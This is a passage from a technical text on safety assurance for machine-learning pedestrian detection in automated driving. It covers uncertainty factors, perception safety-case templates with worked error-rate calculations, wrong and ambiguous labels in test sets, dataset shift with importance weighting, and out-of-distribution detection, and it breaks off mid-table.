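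Sensor properties include range, resolution, noise, calibration and placement. Engineers can use established methods to decide what a sensor must deliver. But to find out how much a noisier camera would reduce a particular trained model's performance, they need a sensitivity study, in which they change the noise level and test the model again.

Labelling uncertainty comes from accidental mistakes and from disagreement between labellers. Established methods can estimate and reduce it by combining several people's labels (a later section covers how well they work).

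Model uncertainty is doubt about what the model has learned and how it will behave in operation. Czarnecki and Salay suggest confidence measures from Bayesian deep learning, which considers many models that fit the training data instead of one. The reliability of these measures is disputed, as a later section explains.

Operational domain uncertainty is doubt about whether the scenes and sensors in operation match those in training. The proposed measure is how often the vehicle encounters novel inputs. Developers can detect these by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and flagging the images it reconstructs badly. The measured frequency depends on the threshold for flagging an image. A threshold that flags 1% of familiar images would give a measured frequency of 1% even on a road with nothing new.

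Czarnecki and Salay do not connect the factors to claim points, so the second column below applies the factors to the running example. "Proxy" means the measure tracks something that usually accompanies the uncertainty.

| Factor | Assertion it weakens | Can developers assess it before deployment? | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual uncertainty | ACP1: a low error rate may rest on too narrow a definition of "pedestrian" | Yes | Proxy |
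| Coverage of development scenarios | ACP3: the test report may say little about rare scenes | Partly; new kinds of scene emerge in the field | Proxy |
| Uncertainty in the situation | ACP3: the test may have fewer obstructed views than the road | Yes, but they should check again in operation | Proxy |
| Sensor properties | An asserted context: the camera may not be in the condition the argument describes | Yes for a new camera, but not for later knocks and wear | Established for the sensor; a sensitivity study for its effect on the model |
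| Labelling uncertainty | ACP3: recorded errors may not be real errors | Yes | Established |
| Model uncertainty | ACP1: models with equal error rates may not be equally safe | Partly; they should also monitor it in operation | Proxy |
| Operational domain uncertainty | ACP2: the described conditions may not fit actual use | No; they can prepare the monitor, but the frequency comes from the road | Proxy |

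### How one unclear definition spreads

The example of a person astride a stopped bicycle shows how the factors affect one another. Suppose the developers' recordings contain 200 such people. The staff who select images think of half of them as cyclists and leave those images out, so the unclear concept of a pedestrian reduces coverage. Labellers then mark 60 of the remaining 100 people as pedestrians and 40 as something else. They disagree most about distant people, because they cannot see whether a foot is on the ground.

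The model now has few examples to learn from, and their labels contradict each other, so retraining could produce either answer. Testing will not reveal the problem clearly. If the test labels have the same 60:40 split, a detector that always answers "pedestrian" for these people will be scored as wrong 40% of the time, even though a braking system needs that answer.

A team that measured each factor separately would find poor coverage, high disagreement between labellers and probably low model confidence. It might open three records, even though the unsettled definition causes all three problems. Collecting more images would add more contradictory labels. Taking the majority's label would make the data consistent but not necessarily correct. The team should settle the definition and relabel the images before measuring the other factors again.

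### Whether the factors can be added up

Engineers combine independent sources of uncertainty in a physical measurement by converting each source into its effect on the result, squaring the effects, adding the squares and taking the square root. For example, two independent sources that contribute 3 and 4 millimetres give a combined uncertainty of 5 millimetres.

Nobody can yet combine the seven factors into a meaningful total score. A 40% disagreement between labellers, a half-hidden pedestrian and a 2% frequency of novel inputs have no common unit. Converting them to one would require knowing how much each factor raises the chance of a perception error, which depends on the other factors. For example, glare may matter more when the pedestrian is far away. The factors also overlap, so adding them would count the doubt about the bicycle three times. Czarnecki and Salay list a systematic analysis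 of the factors' effects as a next step. For now, the factors work as a checklist for finding assurance deficits.

### Classification errors and safe actions

A different approach is to work out which perception errors can cause harm. Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways a part can fail and trace the consequences of each. In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki published a version for perception called classification failure mode and effects analysis (CFMEA). A classifier fails when it mistakes one class for another. The vehicle may still brake if the classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, but it may not if the classifier mistakes the pedestrian for a shadow.

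*Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), by the self-driving truck developer Torc, reports that Salay and colleagues applied failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to a classification model in an automated-driving case study. A case study can show that such an analysis is feasible, but to show that it finds the errors that matter most, engineers would have to compare its findings with collisions, at least in simulation. Torc applies FMEA to the process that produces the model, which could catch problems such as inconsistent labels before training.

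*PURSS* (2020), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues at the University of Waterloo and Intel, deals with what a vehicle should do when its perception is uncertain. It builds on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that includes a minimum following distance. RSS guarantees no collisions if everyone follows the rules and perception is perfect. Under PURSS, perception can return a set of possible states, such as "a vehicle or a fixed obstacle, 20 to 21 metres ahead". The vehicle may take an action only if it would be safe in every state in the set.

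Czarnecki's worked example separates dangerous uncertainty from harmless uncertainty. Perception must detect any obstruction in the lane and measure its distance to within 5 centimetres, with an error level of 10⁻⁹ at all times. Distinguishing a vehicle from a fixed obstacle requires an error level of only 10⁻⁴ for 90% of the time, because stopping is an option in both cases.

The example produces requirements but does not show that any component meets them. If the 10⁻⁹ figure applies to single images, demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take about three billion independent test images without an error. Czarnecki concluded in 2019 that developers could not assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires, but saw a role for it in anticipating risks further ahead. Models have improved greatly since then, but a better model does not reduce the number of images needed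 to support the claim.

Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) also extend RSS in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*. They set a risk threshold and choose safety distances so that the probability of needing larger ones stays below it. The threshold makes the accepted risk explicit, but the result still depends on the perception system's uncertainty estimates being correct.

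### The "missing link" safety case

The running example claims that an error rate below 1% of images, with a quick enough response, makes the component acceptably safe. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, try to replace this kind of leap with a calculation. Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), starts with an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by a perception error. It then divides that limit in four steps:

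1. Divide the crashes by hazard. Each hazard pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. A remainder covers crashes that the hazard analysis missed.
2. For each hazard, multiply three probabilities: that the scenario occurs, that a dangerous sequence of errors occurs in it, and that the sequence leads to a crash. A separate claim states that no other sequence could cause the crash, and CFMEA can supply evidence for it.
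3. Divide the probability of a dangerous sequence by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain or crowding.
4. Calculate the probability of the sequence from the error rate on single images or scans, which developers can test.

Engineers can therefore trace a test result up to the crash probability. After retraining the model, they mainly have to repeat the tests in step 4, and the figures above follow automatically.

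Salay and colleagues demonstrated the template on PointPillars, a network that finds objects in laser scans. They used KITTI, a public dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight, and considered one hazard, a stopped car ahead. From physics and simulation they worked out that the network would have to miss the car in at least 14 scans before the vehicle stopped braking for long enough to hit it. An approach lasts at most 55 scans. If p is the chance of missing the car in one scan and the misses are independent, the probability of a dangerous sequence is at most:

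Σ C(55, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(55 − k), for k from 14 to 55

C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k scans out of 55. The results were:

| Scene | Scans tested | Miss rate | Upper limit on miss rate (99% confidence) | Upper limit on dangerous sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

When the two kinds of scene are weighted by how common they are, the upper limit is about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car every 500 metres and a crash after every dangerous sequence, which gives a crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for each tenth of a second of driving, or one crash in about 5,000 kilometres. The road-testing example under ISO 21448 required 3.85 million kilometres. Some of the difference comes from deliberately cautious assumptions, so the crash figure is an upper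 limit rather than a forecast.

Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the limit, even though the network missed slightly fewer cars in them, because their sample is small. The network missed three cars in 67 scans. This is an assurance deficit that more crowded scans could reduce. The approximation behind the 11.0% is also poor with so few misses. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence gives about 15.4%, which makes the overall limit roughly 16 times as high.

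The assumption that misses are independent matters even more. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if the network misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. If the network never detected one in every thousand stopped cars, those cars alone would produce ten times as many dangerous sequences as the published limit allows, but the average miss rate per scan would barely change.

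Two further assumptions need their own records. For the remainder in step 1, Salay and colleagues suggest using a list of crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes in the United States. Human drivers caused those crashes, and an automated vehicle may crash in other ways. The template also assumes that every other component works as designed. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, warn that components engineers usually class as not safety-relevant can contribute to hazards once artificial intelligence is involved.

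### Bayesian networks for perception limits

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each element. Gansch and Adee's calculation about overlooked objects uses such a network with assumed figures. One table gives the probability of each kind of object being on the road, and another gives how often the camera system reports each kind.

Such a network also lets engineers reason backwards from an error to its likely cause. In the staged crossings described earlier, the detector missed 12% of pedestrians with a low sun behind them and 0.5% of the others. If low sun affects 1% of encounters, it accounts for about 20% of all misses. A team investigating a missed pedestrian would know to check the sun's position early.

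However, the tables grow quickly as conditions are added. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and most of the rare ones will have no data, so engineers have to fill the gaps with judgement or assume that the conditions act separately. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) examines the related problem of how a weakness in one part of a system spreads to others.

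### Released vehicles and end-to-end models

Manufacturers have had to combine such methods to get a vehicle approved. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives itself in certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over. The framework combines systems engineering with Bayesian data analysis and planned experiments, and covers faults, performance limits and insufficient specifications together. Regulatory approval is stronger evidence than a worked example that the framework is practical, but it does not show that each estimate of uncertainty was right.

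All the methods above for tracing perception errors need a perception output to examine, but some newer "end-to-end" driving models turn camera images directly into a planned path or steering commands. Developers can train these models on recordings of human driving, without labels for pedestrians. Scenario coverage, obstructed views, sensor properties and changes in operating conditions still matter as much. However, the unclear concept is now "good driving" rather than "pedestrian", and careful drivers can choose different paths without any of those choices being a labelling error.

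The lower steps of ISCaP cannot be used in this case. Without a list of detected objects, developers cannot count the scans in which the model missed a car, so they have to estimate the crash probability in each scenario from the vehicle's behaviour. They can add a second output that lists detected pedestrians and test that instead, but the argument then needs a new asserted inference that the steering depends on what this output contains. Counter-evidence would be a drive in which the output correctly lists a pedestrian and the model steers towards them anyway.

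## Wrong and ambiguous labels in training and test data

To test a pedestrian detector, a team counts how often its answers differ from the labels. This count equals the detector's number of errors only if every label is right. Labellers make mistakes, and competent people disagree about some street scenes. These two problems need different remedies, but most datasets store only a single "yes" or "no" for each image, so the team can't tell from the label whether it is mistaken or disputed.

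### Mistakes and ambiguous cases

A label is wrong if a correct one exists and the labeller chose another. For example, if a tired labeller clicks "no" on a sharp photograph of a woman crossing the street, anyone who looks again can correct it. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) calls a case ambiguous if labellers will disagree because nobody can fully observe the true label, and it describes two causes of ambiguity in street scenes.

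One cause is that the image itself is unclear. A distant, blurred or half-hidden shape might be a person or a post. The shape has a correct label, which neighbouring video frames might reveal, but a labeller cannot determine it from the single image.

The other cause is a definition that leaves some cases undecided. Under a common rule, anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian, which settles the earlier case of a person astride a stopped bicycle. The rule does not help when a parked car hides both feet. More rules would settle more cases, but never all of them, and labellers start to forget the rules as the guide gets longer.

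### Why a mistake matters more in test data

Suppose 1,000 training images show people in dark coats at dusk, and labellers have wrongly marked 50 of them, at random, as containing no person. The other 950 are labelled correctly, so a model with enough examples will probably still learn the right answer. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that labels from email users contain more errors than the best spam filters make, even when the filters learned from those labels.

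This tolerance has limits. Cormack and Kołcz also cite experiments in which naturally occurring label errors harmed filters substantially, and more than artificial errors did. This is probably because people tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of example. If labellers usually overlook people behind parked cars, the detector will learn to overlook them too, but a test with correct labels can measure the extra errors.

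Wrong test labels distort the measured error rate. Cormack and Kołcz calculate that if 6% of test labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could appear to have any rate from 5.5% to 6.5%. A filter with a true error rate of 1% could appear to have any rate from 5% to 7%, so the test might rank the worse filter first. In the running example, wrong test labels weaken the asserted solution at ACP3, the link between the error-rate claim and the test report. Cormack and Kołcz recommend using naturally occurring labels for training and more accurate ones for measurement.

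### The range of possible error rates

Let e be the share of test images on which the model and the labels disagree, and n the share of labels that are wrong. A model that answers yes or no is wrong if it disagrees with a right label or agrees with a wrong one. If b is the share of images on which it disagrees with a wrong label, and is therefore right, then:

true error rate = (e − b) + (n − b) = e + n − 2b

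Since b cannot be below zero or above the smaller of e and n:

|e − n| ≤ true error rate ≤ e + n

These limits also hold when there are more than two possible answers.

Suppose the developers retrain the pedestrian detector, and the new version's output differs from the label on 80 of the 10,000 test images, or 0.8%. An auditor checks 1,000 labels at random and finds 5 wrong, or 0.5%. At that rate, the test set would have 50 wrong labels. If all 50 are on those 80 images, the detector made 30 errors; if none are, it made 130, because its output also matched 50 wrong labels. The true error rate is therefore between 0.3% and 1.3%, so the developers cannot tell from this test whether the detector meets its 1% limit.

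The audit also checked only a sample of the labels, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong labels runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. If the share is at the upper end, the true error rate could be almost 2%. The true error rate could also be zero, because if 0.8% of the labels were wrong, they could account for every disagreement. These limits apply to the 10,000 test images, and extending them to new images adds the sampling error of the test itself.

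*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) considers the case where the share of wrong labels, n, is known and the labeller's mistakes are independent of the model's. Here, with a measured error rate e, those assumptions would give a true error rate of (e − n) / (1 − 2n), or about 0.3%, which is almost the best case. The assumptions are hard to defend for a pedestrian detector, because partly hidden people are difficult for both labellers and models. Lam and Stork also derive limits for cases where the mistakes are not independent.

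An average can also hide where the wrong labels are. Burton and Herd warn that unconscious bias may concentrate labelling errors in particular kinds of input. Fifty wrong labels are 0.5% of the test set, but if they all belong to the same 200 images of partly hidden people, a quarter of the labels for such people are wrong. (A later section covers the method by which Herd and Burton use subjective logic to adjust a test result for label quality.)

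### Where to look for wrong labels

To narrow the range in the example, the team has to find out which images have wrong labels. A larger random audit would better estimate how many there are, but even if the team knew that exactly 50 labels were wrong, the range would still be 0.3% to 1.3%.

Suppose experts review all 80 disagreements and find that the label was wrong in 40 cases, which leaves 40 real errors and an error rate of 0.4%. This rate may be too low, because the review leaves out every image on which the detector and the label are both wrong. Reviewing only the disagreements can lower the measured error rate but cannot raise it.

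The team should therefore also check a random 1,000 of the 9,920 images on which the detector and the labels agree. If the experts find no wrong labels, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong labels among these images is 0.3%, or about 30 images. The detector then made at most about 70 errors, which is below the limit of 100. Two wrong labels in the sample would raise this maximum to about 102. This calculation assumes that the experts make no mistakes.

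### Label errors in standard test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm used a trained model's predictions to flag suspicious labels. Five online workers then independently reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest sets. They could choose the existing label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. By this standard, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets. The table shows four of the image sets.

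| Test set | Images | Wrong labels | Share | Majority for the suggested label | No majority | Majority for both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 10,000 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 | 32 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 10,000 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 | 210 | 57 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 50,000 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 | 598 | 890 |

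Only about half of the ImageNet labels counted as wrong had a clear replacement. For CIFAR-10, the workers reached no majority on most such labels. The published error rates therefore include ambiguous images as well as mistakes. A team that uses such a rate as n assumes that each of these images has a single right answer.

Estimated label error rates also depend on how carefully reviewers check the labels. Experts later reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images and spent an average of 67 seconds on each label, compared with about five seconds for the online workers. They rejected 16% of the labels that the algorithm had not flagged, most often because a second label also applied. This raised the estimate for ImageNet from about 6% to nearly 20%.

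Removing the label errors barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. On the mislabelled images alone, however, the model that agreed best with the original labels fell to 29th place when scored against the corrected labels, and the model in last place rose to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes, in which case model errors and label errors would not be independent. The size of the reversal is hard to interpret because the researchers used ResNet-50, a mid-sized model, to select the images and suggest corrections, which may have favoured similar models.

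### How much people disagree

Five opinions are too few to tell a careless click from a real difference of judgement. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by 2,571 people, or about 51 per image. They chose these images partly because their low resolution (32 by 32 pixels) leads people to give different answers.

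Most of the images still caused little disagreement. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) calculated a label-uncertainty score from these judgements, and more than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. It also found that more accurate models made a larger share of their errors on images whose labels people found uncertain. This is another reason to doubt that label errors and model errors are independent.

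Schwirten and colleagues studied ambiguity in EuroCity Persons, a dataset of street scenes. Their measure concerns the question "Is this a human being?", which labellers can answer with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". If q is the share of labellers who can't tell and y is the share of "yes" among the definite answers, then:

ambiguity = 1 − (1 − q) × 2 × |y − 1/2|

If six labellers out of ten answer "yes", two answer "no" and two can't tell, q is 0.2, y is 0.75 and the ambiguity is 0.6. A unanimous "yes" or "no" gives 0 and an even split gives 1.

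The researchers used a model to estimate how people would have answered, rather than collecting new votes, and then removed training examples with an ambiguity of at least 0.65. The detector trained on the remaining examples made fewer false detections but missed slightly more people, especially partly hidden ones, because many of the removed examples showed such people. Schwirten and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that specialises in annotation quality, recommend this kind of pruning as long as the data remain representative. In a braking system, the extra misses may outweigh the benefit of fewer false detections.

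Pruning the test set is riskier. It improved every score for both versions of the detector, although neither version had changed. The detector will still encounter hard-to-see pedestrians on the road, so a safety argument that cites the better scores should state which pedestrians were removed from the test set.

### Flawed tests in AI benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI models have similar problems. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair faults in real software, and automated tests serve as the labels by determining whether it has succeeded. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a human-validated subset of an earlier one. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

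In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of those problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each one and found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now marks the benchmark "Flawed".

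The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. About 82 of them were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. Like a review of disagreements alone, the audit could not reveal tests that wrongly accept bad solutions to the other 362 problems.

### What labelling procedures leave open

The simplest safeguard is to have several people label each image and take the majority answer. If five labellers are each wrong on 5% of images and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 0.12%. Majority voting works badly for images that mislead most people. If each labeller independently has a 60% chance of mislabelling such an image, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, and adding more labellers raises the error rate.

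Statistical methods can give more weight to reliable labellers. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, describes how Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated clinicians' error rates from how they disagreed, without knowing the right answers. Su finds that several mediocre labellers can provide as much information as one expert. But methods that assume independent labellers become less reliable when the labellers make similar mistakes. Su advises against treating the estimated labels as correct, because any errors in them carry over into the test result. Su instead estimates the model's error rate directly.

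Agreement statistics indicate how consistent labellers are. One of the most common, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 10,000 images and each marks 100 as showing a pedestrian in the path, but only 50 of these are the same images. They agree on 99% of images, but because "no" is so common, they would agree on 98.02% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.49. Even a high kappa can't show whether both people misread the labelling guide in the same way, or which images they disagree on.

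Adjudication sends those images to an expert or a panel. The adjudicators can correct many mistakes, but they never see images that everyone labelled wrongly in the same way. They may also disagree with each other. In the ImageNet review, the experts initially disagreed on 23% of the images, then settled on a single answer for each. A dataset that stores only the final answer doesn't record that disagreement.

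A team can avoid this loss by keeping all the answers. When Peterson and colleagues trained models on the full spread of answers instead of single labels, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a much less similar set. The models were also far less confident when they were wrong. However, a 60:40 split looks the same whether people could not see the object or interpreted the rule differently. Asking separate questions, such as "Is this a person?" and "Is a foot on the ground?", and allowing "can't tell" helps distinguish the two causes.

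### When a majority vote hides a missing requirement

Suppose 40 of the 10,000 test images show someone standing on the line at the edge of the lane. Five labellers record whether a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path, but the labelling guide does not define how wide the path is. Three of them count only the lane, while the other two add half a metre on each side. The majority answer is "no" for all 40 images, and the dataset stores only that answer.

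The retrained detector also outputs "no", so none of these images is among its 80 disagreements. An auditor who shares the majority's reading of the guide finds no wrong labels either. So e and n stay the same, even though nobody has decided how close the vehicle may pass to a person. More votes cannot settle that distance, because it depends on how accurately the vehicle steers and how much risk is acceptable.

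If the team had kept the votes, it would have 40 images with a three-to-two split. Random mistakes alone could explain that number, because if each labeller mislabelled 2% of images at random, about 38 of the 10,000 would split this way. But random splits would be scattered across many kinds of scene, whereas these all show a person at the edge of the lane. Sorting the split votes by scene would therefore reveal the missing requirement.

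Developers who reuse a public dataset can adopt such decisions without noticing. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking pedestrians, treats upright people as targets, including cyclists and skaters, but lists people who are sitting or lying down as distractors. That may be reasonable for tracking, but if a vehicle developer used these labels for testing, a person who had fallen in the road would not count as a target, even if every label followed the benchmark's rules.

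The doubt about the edge of the lane needs a deficit record at ACP1, the inference from a low error rate to acceptable safety. The gap is that nobody has decided how wide the path must be or knows how often the detector answers "no" for someone the vehicle could hit. Counter-evidence would be a simulated drive in which the vehicle strikes a person labelled as outside its path. Whoever writes the requirements should own the record, since the labelling team cannot decide the width. If the requirements include the extra half metre and this changes all 40 labels to "yes", the detector's disagreements rise from 80 to 120, or 1.2% of images.

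## Differences between test data and operating conditions

Even if every label in a test set is right, the vehicle may encounter a different mix of images on the road, as in the earlier example of deep shadow. Researchers use the term "dataset shift" for any difference between the distributions of development data and operational data. The developers of the pedestrian detector cite a test report as evidence for an error rate on the road, so their argument depends on the unstated assumption that any dataset shift is too small to matter. This assumption combines several claims, and each needs different data to refute it.

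### Types of dataset shift

Let x be an image and y the right answer for it. P(x) is how often each image occurs, P(y) is how often each answer is right, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer for image x. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, compared the conflicting definitions in the literature and proposed a common set. Here "test" stands for the developers' test images and "op" for operation:

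- Covariate shift: P_test(x) ≠ P_op(x), while P(y | x) stays the same. The safety argument silently claims that the test has the same mix of images as the road. Unlabelled images from the road can refute this.
- Prior probability shift: P_test(y) ≠ P_op(y), while P(x | y) stays the same. The silent claim is that a pedestrian is in the path as often in the test as on the road. Unlabelled images can refute this only with the help of an extra assumption.
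- Concept shift: P_test(y | x) ≠ P_op(y | x), while P(x) stays the same. The silent claim is that the right answer for a given image has not changed. Refuting it takes fresh labels.

(Anyone who looks up the original formulas should know that Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "test" for the stage at which the classifier is deployed, which safety engineers call operation.)

Both parts of a distribution can change at once. For example, the new stand-up vehicle from the earlier list of doubts brings new images and may also change who counts as a pedestrian. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such combinations rarer than the other types of change and too hard for anyone to solve.

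They treat sample selection bias as a cause of shift rather than a type. If s = 1 means that an image got into the test set, then:

P_test(x, y) = P(s = 1 | x, y) × P_op(x, y) / P(s = 1)

The implicit assumption is that an image's content did not affect whether it was included in the dataset. If a faulty disk loses images at random, the assumption holds and the loss causes no shift. If the drivers recorded only during office hours, selection depends on the input x and can produce covariate shift. If staff keep every image with a pedestrian but only a tenth of the others, selection depends on the label y and produces prior shift. If they discard images on which labellers disagree, selection depends on both x and y, and any of the three types of shift can result. Developers can check for these effects before release if they logged what they discarded and why.

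### The same detector by day and by night

Suppose the developers extend the operating conditions to include night driving. The detector errs on 0.5% of images by day and 3% at night, and 10% of the test images come from the night. The test then gives:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.75%

The claim of less than 1% passes. But the vehicles turn out to do 30% of their driving at night, so the error rate on the road is:

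0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.25%

The claim fails because the mix of images has changed, which is known as covariate shift. The detector and the correct label for each image are the same as before.

If q is the share of night images, the error rate is 0.5% + 2.5% × q, which reaches 1% when q is 20%. The developers can replace the implicit claim with one that a reviewer can check: less than 20% of the images in operation are taken at night. The times of randomly chosen moments of driving are enough to refute this claim. If 300 of 1,000 such moments are at night, the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 27% to 33%, which is well above 20%.

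Counting turns an uncertainty into a risk with a known probability. Burton and Herd see this conversion as the task of safety assurance wherever certainty cannot be achieved.

The deficit belongs at ACP3 because the description of the operating conditions is correct but the test report does not represent those conditions. If the description had still excluded night and customers had driven at night, the deficit would belong at ACP2.

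### Importance weighting and where it breaks down

Developers who know the mix of images on the road can correct the old result without running a new test. In importance weighting, they multiply the result for each image by P_op(x) / P_test(x). If the test of 10,000 images had 45 errors on 9,000 day images and 30 errors on 1,000 night images, each day image gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, and each night image a weight of 0.3 / 0.1, or 3:

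(45 × 0.78 + 30 × 3) / 10,000 = 1.25%

The corrected figure is less precise because it relies heavily on the 1,000 night images. Weighting changes the 95% confidence interval from 0.58%–0.92% to 0.92%–1.58%. The test no longer shows that the error rate is below 1%, but it does not quite show that the rate is above 1%.

The method would be useless if the test had only ten night images. Each would have a weight of 300, so a single error among them would add three percentage points to the estimate. If the detector's true error rate at night is 3%, it has a 74% chance of getting all ten right, which would give an estimate of 0.35%. Any error would raise the estimate to at least 3.35%, so the method could never produce the true figure of 1.25%.

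If there are no night images, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a version of this problem called censorship, in which a fixed rule excludes some inputs from the data. The only remedy for the pedestrian detector is to collect night images.

The weights above are also valid only if the night images in the test resemble night images on the road. If the testers recorded only on brightly lit main streets and the vehicle also uses dark side streets, the weighted result will probably be too low. A team can try to estimate weights for whole images by training a classifier to tell test images from road images. This requires accurate probabilities from the classifier, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues warn that many algorithms produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

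### More pedestrians than in the test

The calculation for prior shift is slightly different. Suppose the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in the path and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of images without one. Its error rate is about 0.6% in a test where 1% of images have a pedestrian in the path, but rises to about 1.26% on streets near schools, where the share is 8%.

The developers can estimate that share from the detector's own answers. If q is the share of images with a pedestrian in the path, the share of "yes" answers is:

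r = 0.9 × q + 0.005 × (1 − q), so q = (r − 0.005) / 0.895

If the detector outputs "yes" on 7.66% of images, the estimated share of images with pedestrians, q, is 8%. This estimate is correct only if P(x | y) has not changed, so that the rates of misses and false alarms are the same on the road as in the test. Reflections on wet streets could raise the false-alarm rate to 6.8%. The detector would then output "yes" on the same 7.66% of images if only 1% of all images contained pedestrians, and its error rate would be almost 7%. Labelling a few dozen of the "yes" images would distinguish the two cases, because about 94% would show a pedestrian in the first case and about 12% in the second.

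### A new definition of "pedestrian"

Suppose the company decides to count riders of stand-up vehicles as pedestrians. In the day-and-night test, 100 of the 10,000 images show such a rider in the path. These images were labelled "no", and the detector also output "no", so the test counted all 100 answers as correct. Under the new definition they are all errors, and the error rate rises from 0.75% to 1.75% without any change to the images.

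Importance weighting cannot reveal this. The images occur as often as before, so every weight is 1 and the weighted error rate is still 0.75%. If riders also become twice as common, weighting makes the estimate worse, because the old labels mark every image of a rider as a success. Giving these images more weight lowers the estimate to 0.74%, while the true error rate rises to about 2.7%. No other set of weights would help, because the errors are missing from the old labels, so the team has to relabel the 100 images.

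### How far performance falls in bad weather and at night

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset. They tested the detectors, without adapting them, on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right.

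The largest fall in score was 62.9% in relative terms, at night, which would take a score of 0.60 to about 0.22. Averaged over the four conditions, the least robust detector kept 69% of its clear-weather score. Scores fell most for buses and were comparatively stable for cars.

Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the change in environment, but their design does not support that. The clear images and the other images come from different datasets, so differences in cameras, streets and labelling may have contributed. The night set is also small, with 487 images containing 829 people but only 22 trucks, and the overall score weights trucks and people equally.

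*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) avoids the first problem by taking both its day and night images from BDD100K. It reports that a detector trained on daytime images performs much worse at night, so darkness itself seems to cause part of the loss. Both results show what can happen when developers leave a condition out of the training data and rely on a daytime test. They don't predict how a detector trained on night images would perform.

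### Detectors for unfamiliar images

Reweighting and relabelling help only with differences that somebody has identified. For other differences, developers often rely on an out-of-distribution detector, the kind of filter whose three deficits were described earlier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that an image can be unfamiliar even inside the operational design domain. For example, a traffic-sign recogniser built for Europe may have been trained on too few images of a rare European sign to recognise it. A monitor that checks only whether an image falls outside the domain would not flag that sign.

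Researchers usually report two measures. AUROC is the probability that the filter ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than chance. FPR95 is the filter's error rate on one kind of image when it classifies 95% of the other kind correctly. Papers differ on which kind they count as "positive", so an FPR95 of 34% can mean that the filter lets through 34% of unfamiliar images or flags 34% of familiar ones. A deficit record should state which of these errors the figure measures.

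*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) uses the Cityscapes street scenes as familiar images. These are its results for four methods when the unfamiliar images come from a dataset of Indian roads:

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| GMM | 99.78% | 0.79% |
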